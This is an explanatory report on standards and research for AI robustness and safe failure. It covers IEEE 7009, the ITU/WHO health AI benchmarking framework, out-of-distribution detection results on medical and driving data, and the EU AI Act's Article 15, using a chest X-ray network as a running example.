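### P7009.1 and interventions during operation

A single pump can handle a false reading but cannot detect that hundreds of others had the same fault that week. Only the manufacturer could spot the pattern, trace it to a software update and withdraw the update. IEEE's extension project, P7009.1, is about managing safety once systems are in use.

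According to IEEE, the extension defines capabilities that help a system in operation "preserve freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". These capabilities are meant to be part of a safety management system, an organisation's procedures for finding hazards, investigating incidents and correcting what went wrong. The scope does not specify who should intervene when a system behaves anomalously, or how quickly.

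The group's search terms for the extension include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "never event", the medical term for a serious mistake that should never happen. Many of the sources collected for the extension concern patient safety, such as a WHO draft guideline on reporting adverse events and several reviews of incident reporting in hospitals. Hospitals have long experience of collecting incident reports, so this seems a good place to start, although a report normally depends on someone noticing that something went wrong.

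Farrell and colleagues still called the extension forthcoming in June 2026.

### Who uses IEEE 7009?

There is little public evidence that developers use IEEE 7009. *Pertinent Standard*, a documentation page from the robotics company MYBOTSHOP, describes a project that applies P7009 to robots in shops. The developers simulate sensor faults, navigation errors and sudden obstacles, and check whether the robot stops, takes another route or moves to a safe area. The page gives no test results. It also uses the draft's number, P7009, so it is unclear whether the developers worked from the published standard.

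It is reasonable to start testing in simulation, where a robot that fails to stop can't hurt anyone, but simulation can miss problems with real machines. In another case study in the workshop report, engineers tested a robotic arm for catching space debris, first in simulation and then on physical equipment. Hardware limits interfered with some requirements that the arm had appeared to meet in simulation.

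The same report names IEEE 7009 as initial guidance for people who build autonomous systems. This endorsement comes from specialists but is not independent, because Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher also co-wrote the earlier paper on the standard's development with the chair of its working group. No independent assessment of IEEE 7009 appears to have been published. A useful one would introduce the same faults into comparable systems, some designed to the standard and some not, and count how often each group reached a safe state in time.

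## How did the ITU/WHO group want health AI to be evaluated?

The ITU/WHO focus group planned to test health AI independently. Developers would submit their systems, and the group would run them on medical data the developers had never seen. Over five years the group wrote much of the guidance for such tests, but never finished the documents describing the evaluation process and the platform for running it.

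### How the group was organised

The group's final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, lists seven working groups and 24 topic groups. The working groups dealt with matters common to all health AI, such as ethics, data handling and clinical evaluation. Each topic group applied the shared guidance to one health problem, such as malaria detection or falls among the elderly. Regulators took part directly. According to ITU, officials from Germany, China and India were vice-chairs of the working group on regulation, and the European Medicines Agency had an observer in it.

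According to the list ITU compiled at the end, the group planned 51 numbered deliverables and completed 32. Four other outputs, three on dentistry and one on COVID-19, bring the total to 36.

| Pillar | Planned | Completed | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 1 | 1 | ethics and governance |
| Regulation | 3 | 3 | regulatory concepts, good practices for manufacturers |
| Technology | 21 | 11 | requirements, data, training, technical tests |
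| Clinical evaluation and use cases | 26 | 17 | guidance on clinical evaluation, 15 topic group documents |

### From the intended use to a hidden test set

An evaluation starts with what the product is for. ITU's *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2022), known in the group as DEL2.2, is a checklist of about 130 pages for manufacturers and regulators. It draws on existing rules such as ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The maker of the chest X-ray network would name the disease by its code in the International Classification of Diseases, describe the patients and users, and state whether a radiologist can overrule the network. The maker would also specify the input data, including the type of X-ray machine.

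A narrow intended use reduces the evidence a manufacturer needs. ITU comments that if a product is intended to support diagnosis only in white women, nobody needs to know how it performs in black men, though the manufacturer may have to warn users. A developer could exploit this, just as it could exploit the short list of machines described earlier. In another item, ITU partly addresses this by asking manufacturers to analyse the risks of foreseeable use on patients outside the specification.

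The manufacturer then turns the purpose into numerical requirements. In ITU's example, 95% of radiologists must be able to detect a cancer with the product, so the algorithm needs a sensitivity of 97%. These figures are illustrative, but the second does not follow from the first, because the 95% is a share of radiologists and the 97% is a share of cancers. A network that finds 97 of 100 cancers helps very little if radiologists ignore its flags. A requirement on the share of cancers that radiologists find when they use the network would be easier to test.

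A separate deliverable, DEL3, covers the requirements for a generic health AI system. ITU describes it as a basis for designing the system and planning its verification and validation, so it connects the intended use to the later tests.

Several deliverables cover test data. DEL5.1 lists acceptance criteria for data that hospitals and others submit to the group, DEL5.3 gives general guidance on labelling, and DEL5.4 describes quality checks that reduce errors in training and test data. The group also drafted documents on acquiring and sharing data but did not complete them.

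Labelling requires a gold standard, the best available evidence of the right answer. ITU asks manufacturers to justify the one they choose. In its example, the gold standard for blood pressure is a measurement from inside the body. For a collapsed lung, a CT scan can show small cases that are invisible on an ordinary X-ray. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung and radiologists reading the X-rays find 90. If their readings serve as the labels, a network that finds all 100 will appear to have raised ten false alarms.

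The test data must then stay hidden, because a developer with access to the films could train the network on them, and the score would mainly show how well the network had memorised the answers. ITU calls an undisclosed test set for each use case the core of the benchmarking framework, and DEL5.5 covers how to keep the data secret and comply with privacy law.

Hiding the films doesn't fully solve this problem, because developers can also learn from the scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of the X-ray network, each of which would find 85% of collapsed lungs in the long run, and the hidden set contains 100 films showing a collapsed lung. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 92% on average, by luck alone. The organisers could limit the number of submissions or keep a second hidden set for the final result.

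Because the films are hidden, a hospital considering a purchase cannot check whether they resemble its own and must rely on the organisers' description of the machines and patients.

### Running the benchmark and following the product into use

DEL7 introduces standardised benchmarking and sets out the requirements for a benchmarking platform. DEL7.2 covers tests that run entirely on a computer and draws on experience from AI competitions. According to ITU, three related documents remained unfinished. DEL7.1 was to describe the whole evaluation process, DEL7.3 was to cover methods for assessing data and AI, including how to find bias, and DEL7.5 was to describe the assessment platform. DEL7.1 and DEL7.5 were last updated in May 2020, more than three years before the group closed.

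Clinical evaluation follows benchmarking because a good benchmark score does not show that patients benefit. DEL7.4 (ITU, 2023) gives clinicians, regulators and health systems a framework for judging how well and how safely an AI system would work where they intend to use it. The group gave special attention to settings with few resources. This focus on the local setting fits the evidence from outside hospitals described earlier.

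In the manufacturer's checklist, ITU also asks for a clinical evaluation that compares the product with alternatives, including ones without machine learning, on benefit, safety and performance. For the X-ray network, one alternative might be a rule that puts films from the emergency department at the front of the queue. If that rule got urgent films read almost as quickly, the hospital would have little reason to accept the network's risks.

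After release, the manufacturer needs a surveillance plan for the specific product and a procedure for handling complaints. For systems that continue to learn in use, ITU also asks the manufacturer to specify what triggers an update, how to check the quality of new data, and how far the algorithm and its output may change. Users should be told about significant changes and, where the design allows, be able to reject, delay or reverse them. The manufacturer then has to keep every earlier version of the model. ITU warns that such a system can end up very different from the original, which would make the original test results a poor guide to its current performance.

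### Robustness and safe failure in the checklist

Most entries in DEL2.2 consist of a requirement and a set of checklist items. An auditor can tick an item when the right document exists. A testable criterion needs a measure, a limit and the conditions in which the limit applies, and the items on robustness and failure mostly lack these.

| Subject | What ITU asks of the manufacturer | What an auditor can check |
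|---|---|---|
| Robustness | assess the risk from "lack of robustness" and define adversarial examples for testing | whether the assessment and examples exist |
| Distribution shift | write a risk analysis that "considers a drift in data" | whether the analysis covers drift |
| Unfamiliar inputs | specify the reaction to missing, conflicting, badly formatted or out-of-range data | whether the specification exists and the product follows it |
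| Safe failure | match risks with measures, such as a "kill switch" or a "failover system" without machine learning | whether the risk table contains the measures |

The item on faulty inputs comes closest to a testable criterion. If the maker of the X-ray network specifies that corrupted files go straight to a radiologist, a tester can corrupt 100 files and count how many reach the radiologist. This kind of test would catch the fault in the earlier example, where the software treated a missing score as a zero. Under another item, the manufacturer specifies what the user sees when an input is wrong or the software has an internal error.

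An X-ray of a hand would pass most of these checks because it has the right file format and its pixel values fall in the normal range. ITU also lists incorrect metadata and unreasonable combinations of features as possible faults. Checking the metadata could catch the hand X-ray only if its label disagreed with the request, and the manufacturer would have to work out what an unreasonable combination of pixels looks like.

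To check for drift, ITU suggests looking at the averages and distributions of features, either singly or in combination. An average alone can miss a change. If a new X-ray machine makes the bright areas brighter and the dark areas darker by the same amount, the average brightness may not change, but the spread of values does.

ITU is less definite about stability. A note in the checklist gives four ways to understand the term, including a limit on how fast the output can change and resistance to any perturbation up to a size ε, but does not choose between them. Two manufacturers could therefore both report that their networks are stable without their results being comparable.

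ITU asks manufacturers to set "quantitative" quality criteria and to assess which minimum values their metrics must reach to avoid unacceptable risk. For the X-ray network, a manufacturer could require a sensitivity of at least 87% on every listed make of machine, measured on at least 100 films from each make that show a collapsed lung. But ITU lets the manufacturer choose the figures, as ISO/IEC do in the draft of Part 3, so the same conflict of interest arises.

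The requirement to derive safety measures from the risk analysis uses the word "shall", but ITU says that the publication contains no legally binding requirements. The group also considered a separate deliverable on risk management in health AI, but it did not go ahead.

### The radiology group and its missing results

The radiology topic group, led by Darlington Ahiale Akogo of minoHealth AI Labs in Ghana, worked on systems like the one in the chest X-ray example. ITU summarises the group's task as detecting disease in two- or three-dimensional medical images. The group used a public dataset and DenseNet-121, a widely used image-recognition network. It adapted a network already trained on other images, which is called transfer learning.

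The summary lacks detail where an evaluation most needs it. Its "gold standard" entry is deep learning, which is the method under test and not a source of correct answers. Its data annotation entry is "not mentioned". It lists about 30 metrics but no minimum value for any of them, so a developer could almost always find one on which a network looks good. It also lists sensitivity and recall separately, although they are the same metric.

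Another problem is that developers may already have trained on the public dataset, so it cannot serve as the hidden test set the framework calls for. Of the topic groups in the summary, only the diabetes group mentions undisclosed data. The dermatology and outbreak detection groups mention private data, but it may not have been hidden from developers.

ITU's overview gives no results for the radiology group. It doesn't report sensitivity, the number of films or any comparison between systems. It has no scores for the other groups either. The overview is based on seven replies to a questionnaire, which may explain some of the gaps.

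No group lists a metric for how much performance drops from one hospital, machine or population to another. The chest CT group comes closest, with separate results for lung nodules of different sizes, densities and shapes. The bacterial infection and psychiatry groups list only accuracy, on which the program in the earlier example scored 99% without ever flagging a collapsed lung.

The snakebite group left the clearest evidence of a working benchmark, although it never completed its deliverable. It asked developers to identify snakes from photographs, used experts' identifications as the gold standard, and had a live leaderboard on AIcrowd, a site for AI competitions. It probably helped that photographs of snakes are much easier to share than patients' X-rays.

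### The assessment platform and the trial audits

The Open Code Initiative, a team within the focus group, built software for the benchmarks. ITU describes six packages, for acquiring data, storing it, labelling it, running a model, evaluating its output and reporting the results. The software was meant to go beyond existing competition platforms by covering medical labelling and producing reports for regulators.

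Progress was slow at first. An early status presentation by the Open Code Initiative lists a demonstration version and one submitted model, which detected diabetic retinopathy. The team had not yet written the script to evaluate that model or run a full benchmarking cycle. By the end, according to ITU, the team had a running platform that served as a proof of concept. It also had a package for training a model across several hospitals without moving their data. The code is public, so a hospital or regulator could reuse it.

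Nine topic groups, including radiology, dermatology, malaria and snakebite, took part in trial audits, in which they learned to check their own systems against technical, clinical and regulatory requirements. A second aim was to publish the audit methods and reports in the *Journal of Medical Systems*. The audits had more than one round, and ITU's *FG-AI4H Documents* (2022) lists a presentation on the second version at the December 2022 meeting in Douala, Cameroon.

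ITU says the audits helped groups understand their data and describe it in a standard way. This is useful because a test result means little if nobody knows which patients and machines the data came from. But ITU's account includes no scores and no example of a system that failed an audit or changed because of one.

Seven of the nine groups in the audits completed their deliverables, compared with eight of the other 15. The audits may have helped, but the most active groups were probably the most likely to volunteer for them.

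There appears to be no published count of the topic groups that ran a full benchmark. Nine groups joined the audits, but that number is not a reliable estimate because an audit can consist largely of checking documents. The snakebite group's leaderboard suggests at least one benchmark, though it ran on an outside site.

### The group's own account, and what became of its documents

ITU considers the group a success because it brought together previously scattered guidance on ethics, regulation, technology and clinical evaluation, and built a community of more than 1,000 experts who worked together regularly. Both achievements are plausible, but only benchmark results could show whether the framework can separate good systems from bad ones.

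In the final report, ITU calls the deliverables "a solid starting point" for a benchmarking framework but describes the work as "far from complete". It attributes this mainly to the time needed to assemble the experts and define the problems. Nine of the 24 topic groups did not get far enough to produce a deliverable. The group did not address large language models, which became popular when it was about to close.

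Lack of money may also be a reason the work was unfinished, though ITU does not say so. ITU acknowledges that the results would not have been possible without two grants from the Fondation Botnar, which paid for the platform and for meetings with participants from poorer countries. A hidden benchmark needs permanent staff to hold the data, run the submissions and replace films that have become known.

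The group sent its 36 deliverables to Study Group 16, now Study Group 21, to help it develop technical standards. ITU does not name any Recommendation that resulted from them, so they remain pre-standardisation work.

WHO also published some of the material. Its guidance on ethics and governance came out in June 2021, and ITU issued a deliverable with the same title in 2022. Fraunhofer HHI (2021), a German research institute whose staff helped lead the group, reported that the ethics working group planned workshops with health ministries and companies on applying the guidance.

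The regulatory document went the other way, from ITU to WHO. ITU published *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* in 2022, and BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) lists a 2023 WHO publication with the same title as ITU's. BioDiritto counts it as guidance, but ITU's version carries a notice that it is not "intended as a guidance, as a regulatory framework, or policy". It discusses topics for regulators to consider, such as documentation, data quality and clinical validation. WHO has thus given the group's work on ethics and regulation a wider audience, while the group's testing framework has remained with ITU.

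### The Global Initiative since 2023

The Global Initiative on AI for Health began with plans to continue the testing work. Nearly 400 people from 42 countries attended its first meeting, in Riyadh in late 2023. ITU reports that they drafted a structure with interim leaders for the 15 topic groups that had completed their deliverables. The plans also included acceptance criteria for countries and hospitals that want to deploy an AI system. The hospital buying the X-ray network needs such criteria.

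On 6 December 2023, about a month after the meeting, the transition team put all of this on hold until ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization had signed a formal agreement. It also suspended three meetings planned for 2024, the first in Singapore in March. According to WHO, the initiative's second meeting took place in Singapore a year later than planned.

The initiative now has a steering committee of nine, three from each agency. According to ITU, its aims are shared standards, pooled funding and programmes in an initial 12 to 18 countries. *Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)* (Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sets out strategic priorities for governance across the United Nations. Reports of both meetings and the brief on traditional medicine are available, but the initiative does not appear to have published any benchmark results or the acceptance criteria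 for hospitals.

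## Can a system recognise inputs it was not built for?

A system can recognise some unfamiliar inputs, but current detectors miss many and raise frequent false alarms. The usual approach is anomaly detection, in which software learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags any that differ too much. In the hospital example, a detector should stop an X-ray of a hand before the chest network returns lung scores for it.

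### How anomaly detection works

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". To make this exact, they use a probability density p(x), which is high where normal data are common and low where they are rare. An input x is an anomaly if

p(x) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold. Most detectors compute a score that rises as the density falls, such as −log p(x), and raise an alarm when the score passes a limit.

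Suppose a detector measures only the average brightness of a film, on a scale from 0 to 1. The brightness of ordinary films follows a bell curve around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the hospital tolerates false alarms on 5% of ordinary films, the detector flags anything below 0.40 or above 0.60, about 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. If it tolerates only 1%, the accepted range widens to between 0.37 and 0.63, and the detector misses more of the unfamiliar films.

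An X-ray of a hand with a brightness of 0.5 would pass either way, so a useful detector has to examine the whole image. Directly estimating a density over all the pixels would require an impractical number of films. Ruff and colleagues describe several alternatives. Probabilistic models estimate a simplified density. One-class methods skip the density and draw a boundary around the normal data. Reconstruction methods learn to compress and rebuild normal images, assuming they will rebuild an unfamiliar image badly. Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples.

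These methods generally assume that normal data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs and that the training data are mostly normal. If the hospital's archive contains a few hundred misfiled hand X-rays, the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

Ruff and colleagues also distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a scratch or unusual noise, from semantic ones, such as a dog among pictures of cats. Semantic anomalies are harder to detect because a white dog can resemble a white cat more closely, pixel by pixel, than a black cat does. An input can also be anomalous only because of its context, such as a pedestrian on a motorway rather than a pavement.

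### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions

Four problems are easy to confuse, and a detector built for one may not help with the others.

| Problem | Example for the chest X-ray network | Why it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (OOD) input | an X-ray of a hand | the training data contained nothing like it |
| Uncertain prediction | a faint line that may be the edge of a collapsed lung | the film is ordinary but the answer is unclear |
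| Unknown class | a swallowed coin, which is not among the network's findings | most of the film is familiar, but no available answer is right |
| Adversarial input | a film altered invisibly so that the network misses a collapse | the film looks normal and only the answer is wrong |

Many detectors use the network's confidence to judge how familiar an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a mistake. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, because it never had to learn what distinguishes either animal from an aeroplane.

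The experiments found errors in both directions. Networks were often uncertain about familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct. Confidence scores could barely separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks were also confident about many unfamiliar images. Detectors based on confidence and similar output scores, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

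Other detectors examine a network's features, the internal measurements from which it computes its answer. These detectors can fail for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The area under the curve was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had not learned any features that distinguished dogs from cats.

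### Detection in the ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series mentions detection only briefly, saying that a system can signal a problem when it encounters an adversarial pattern already found in testing. Detection has a larger role in the draft of Part 3, where OOD detection can be the ability being tested if a system relies on handing control to an operator.

The draft describes this ability as flagging inputs "completely out of the system's input data distribution domain". This wording covers the hand X-ray but perhaps not a chest X-ray from a new machine. The draft gives no metric for it, though an assessor could use the false alarm rate and miss rate that ISO/IEC define in Part 1.

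A handover also requires someone to take over, and a driverless car may have nobody at the wheel. IEEE 7009 addresses anomalous behaviour by the system itself, such as the insulin pump's large dose at 3 a.m. Such behaviour can occur even when every input looks ordinary.

### A test with no misses

Ruff and colleagues work through an example in which the anomalies are patients with thyroid disease. The dataset has 3,772 records, each with six measurements, and 93 of the records are anomalies. They used 60% of the records for training, 10% for choosing settings and 30% for testing.

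Missing a patient is worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test, so the target false alarm rate was about 15%. The first attempt reached an area under the curve of only 0.839 on the records used to choose settings, because measurements with wide ranges dominated the others. Rescaling the measurements raised this to 0.986. In the final test, the detector had a false alarm rate of 14.8% and missed no patients.

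But the test set contained only about 28 anomalies. A detector that misses 10% of patients would still catch all 28 about one time in twenty:

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05

The true miss rate could therefore be about 10%. The false-alarm estimate is much more precise because it comes from about 1,100 healthy records. About 163 of these set off the alarm, so only 28 of roughly 191 alarms were correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable when the next step is another blood test.

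### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector has a much lower false alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar scans but wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It then flags 95 unfamiliar scans and 495 ordinary ones, so about 84% of its alarms are false.

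| | Scans | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. If just 10 of the 10,000 scans were unfamiliar, the share would fall to about 2%. For half of the alarms to be correct in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% without lowering the detection rate.

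Whether this is tolerable depends on what has to happen after each alarm. At 100 scans a day, the hospital gets about six alarms, each of which sends a scan to a radiologist without an AI reading. This adds little work if radiologists read every scan anyway. A car whose camera records 30 frames a second would get 1.5 false alarms a second at the same rate, and it can't brake for each one.

Ruff and colleagues recommend choosing a measure of success that fits the use. If fraud analysts can investigate only 50 cases a day, the useful measure is how many of the 50 highest-scoring cases are real fraud. The area under the ROC curve can be misleadingly high when anomalies are rare, because it doesn't show what share of alarms are correct.

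### A high score for the wrong reason

A detector can also score well without detecting the intended defect. Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on photographs of wood, some of which showed stains or small holes. A simple method that compares each image with normal training images scored best, with an area under the curve of 0.947.

An explanation method then showed which pixels had raised the score. On a board with a liquid stain, the detector had reacted to the vertical grain, not the stain. The grain happened to occur alongside defects in the test images, so the detector scored well, but it would probably fail on boards where the two don't occur together.

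The researchers changed the detector so that it effectively blurred the images horizontally, which weakened the grain but left the defects visible. The area fell to 0.87, which they consider a more realistic estimate. The repair was partial, as agreement between the highlighted pixels and the real defects rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Results on medical images

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. They trained one network to classify cells in tissue samples, one to identify instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery and one to tell healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. They then added the detectors without retraining the networks.

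The main comparison used "near-OOD" images, which resemble the training data but differ enough to make the network's answers unreliable. For the brain network, these included scans of stroke patients. The table shows average results for three of the detectors, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. The last column applies these averages to the hospital's 10,000 scans.

| Detector | Area under the curve | Unfamiliar images caught | Correct alarms among all alarms |
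|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns, which uses features from many layers of the network | 0.961 | 88% | 88 of 583 |
| ViM, which combines features and outputs | 0.807 | 51% | 51 of 546 |
| The network's highest class probability | 0.532 | 8% | 8 of 503 |

The example with 95% detection and 5% false alarms was optimistic, because even the best detector, MDSEns, did worse. MDSEns also had the advantage of using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images to weight the layers of the network, so its developers need to know roughly what unfamiliar images to expect.

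The detector also seems to detect new equipment better than new content. For the tissue network, it separated images almost perfectly when the scanner, laboratory, species and cell type had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its high score depends heavily on changes in how the images look. An alarm about a new scanner might be useful to a hospital, but the detector could still miss an unfamiliar disease in an image from an existing scanner.

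Confidence was a particularly poor guide in the surgery videos. When the network labelled a familiar instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79%. Its average confidence in the same label was 94% on videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments it had never seen. Detectors based on the network's outputs had an average area of 0.337 on these videos, so they tended to rate the unfamiliar images as more normal than the familiar ones.

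Results also vary between medical tasks. The method in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reached an area of 0.91 on images of colorectal tissue but only 0.73 on images of skin diseases.

Even a perfect OOD detector would still miss many errors that a model makes on familiar inputs. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, point out that OOD detection struggles with subtle errors on ordinary chest X-rays. For example, if the network misses a small collapsed lung on a typical film, the detector has no reason to flag it because the film itself is not unusual.

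### Results on road scenes

For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 real driving scenes with six cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The scenes include night, rain and snow. The networks learned 19 classes, such as cars, people and buildings, and the researchers tested them on scenes that also contained unknown objects, such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. Some of these objects were there by chance, and the researchers placed others safely on or beside the road.

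The best overall detector, LIDO, scored each lidar point and reached an area under the curve of 0.917, but to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also flagged 32.7% of the ordinary points. Its average precision was 4.4%. Another detector had the highest average precision, 12.6%, but had to flag every ordinary point to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

Each test scan contained about 308 points on unknown objects. If a scan also had 100,000 ordinary points, LIDO would correctly flag about 290 points and wrongly flag about 33,000. These errors wouldn't necessarily cause false emergency stops, because a car could ignore isolated points and wait for a cluster that persists over several scans. The benchmark tests one scan at a time, so it doesn't measure how much this would help.

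False alarms also reduce accuracy on familiar objects, because a car that the detector flags as unknown no longer counts as a car. With a threshold fixed before the test, LIDO's average overlap with the true familiar objects fell from 41% to 23%.

Adding cameras to lidar gave no consistent improvement. With both, one network recognised familiar objects in ordinary scenes much better, but it was worse at detecting unknown ones under all five scoring methods.

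Camera benchmarks can make detectors look better than they are. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) explains that the standard benchmarks score only the road region and ignore sky, buildings and vegetation. A detector therefore loses no points for raising alarms about unusual shopfronts. Yan and colleagues count errors on buildings and vegetation, which makes their test harder but closer to what a car has to process.

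### Can one detector cover every anomaly?

Mathematical results suggest that no detector can cover every anomaly. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection fails if nothing restricts the kinds of familiar and unfamiliar data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can be impossible to learn even when the two kinds of data never overlap. The difficulty arises because any finite set of training data is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar data.

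*No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that the more properties of an image a detector measures, the worse it becomes at finding anomalies in each one. Suppose a detector adds up the squared deviations of independent measurements, and an anomaly is five standard deviations from normal in just one of them. With 10 measurements, the anomaly's total is more than five standard deviations above the average total for normal inputs. With 1,000, it is only about half a standard deviation above, because ordinary variation in the other 999 hides the anomaly.

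Comparisons of real detectors fit this argument. Ruff and colleagues tested several on handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. A reconstruction method detected brightness changes perfectly, but its area under the ROC curve was only 0.404 for digits of altered size. A one-class method scored 0.798 on altered size but 0.137 on brightness, so it usually rated digits with altered brightness as more normal than clean ones.

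One approach is to narrow the domain of use. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates them from familiar ones. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of a known example and reject the rest. If the familiar region is also limited in size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any required accuracy. But that number can be enormous. A grid with ten steps per measurement has a million cells for six measurements and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred.

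Narrowing the domain is more practical in medicine than on the road. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that hospitals take medical images with dedicated devices under standard conditions, so it may be fairly easy to tell photographs of the back of the eye from other images. This can't be assumed, however, since ViM had an area of only 0.553 in the surgery benchmark on images from entirely different procedures, such as eye surgery.

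A hospital can also list many of the unsuitable images it is likely to receive, such as films of hands, knees and children, and train the network to recognise them as "something else". Li and colleagues found that this works when the training examples resemble the inputs that arrive later. Their network, trained to tell keyboards from porcupines with cups and skyscrapers as "something else", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. The method is harder to apply to driving because a carmaker cannot list every object that might fall off a lorry.

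A second reply is to combine detectors, which makes sense when they have different weaknesses. Ruff and colleagues note that combinations have worked well in experiments. But if two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary scans, independently of each other, and either can raise the alarm, together they wrongly flag 9.75%. In the hospital example, that means about 965 false alarms instead of 495.

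Li and colleagues found that adding a confidence score to a feature score helped on some networks and datasets but gave no clear advantage on others. Both scores fail if the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Checking for disagreement among several networks has a similar limit, because with enough training data the networks come to agree even about unfamiliar inputs. Larger networks helped, but even the largest one tested could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

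Training a network to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images improved detection in most of the tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. This could make the method a poor choice for a hospital with new X-ray machines, which needs the network to read the new films correctly, not just flag them.

The remaining option is to monitor outcomes, which can reveal failures that no detector caught. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compared the answers of two models, CheXagent and MedGemma, with reference labels from three collections of X-rays. On one collection, PadChest, MedGemma never reported a finding as present in 21,862 judgements. CheXagent missed every positive case for five of six findings there and 89% of positive cases for the sixth, although some findings had as few as six positive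 cases.

A hospital could notice a failure like MedGemma's without any labels. The chest X-ray network in the earlier example flags about 6% of films from the old machines. At 100 films a day, the chance of a day with no flags is about 0.2%, so one such day would be a good reason to investigate. Detecting subtler failures requires labelled films, which is why the regular retesting in the draft of Part 3 matters.

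Monitoring works only after the system has processed the unfamiliar inputs. A radiologist who reviews the day's films may still find a missed collapsed lung in time to treat it. But if a car crashes because it fails to recognise an overturned lorry, the record of the crash can only help prevent similar crashes by other cars in the fleet.

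## Do these standards have legal force?

None of the three documents has legal force of its own. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but as of December 2026 a manufacturer gains no formal advantage under the Act by following any of them. A voluntary standard can still acquire force in several ways.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard gains legal force most directly when a legislature cites it in a law, so that anyone who breaks the standard also breaks the law. Harmonised standards in the EU have a weaker effect. Companies may ignore them, but those that follow them are legally presumed to meet the requirements the standards cover. A regulator can also recognise a standard, as medical device regulators do, and accept conformity with it as evidence when reviewing a product.

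A buyer can make a standard binding by contract. For example, a hospital or public body could require a supplier to conform to IEEE 7009. Requiring conformity to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 would achieve little because that document contains no requirements, so the buyer would still need to set its own thresholds.

Standards can also matter in court. Suppose a patient sues the manufacturer of the chest X-ray network because the network missed a collapsed lung on a film from a new machine. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the manufacturer took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful manufacturers do. The patient's lawyer could point out that ISO/IEC described this kind of test in 2021. The manufacturer could show in its defense that it followed all six steps, but courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care, not proof, because a whole industry can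 be careless. No published judgment appears to have relied on any of the three documents.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 sets the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for these systems. Spain's AI supervision agency reproduces the article in a guide for companies (AESIA, 2025).

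| Paragraph | Requirement | For the X-ray network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | sensitivity should hold up when the hospital changes machines |
| 3 | accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | the manufacturer states figures such as sensitivity |
| 4 | as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | a corrupted file should not send a patient to the bottom of the queue |
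| 4 | protection against feedback loops, if the system continues to learn | the network should not learn from diagnoses that its own flags have biased |
| 5 | resilience to attacks, including adversarial examples | an invisible change to a film should not hide a collapsed lung |

Paragraph 4 also mentions fail-safe design but does not clearly require it. Providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A manufacturer could therefore comply without a fail-safe plan if it made the system resilient in another way.

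Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. The X-ray reader should do this when it receives a corrupted file, but interruption is less suitable for the insulin pump, which has to keep delivering some insulin, or for a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not impose duties by themselves.

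Article 15 sets no numerical requirements. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for giving general objectives without metrics or acceptability thresholds. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but providers need more definite specifications, and the EU relies on harmonised standards to supply them.

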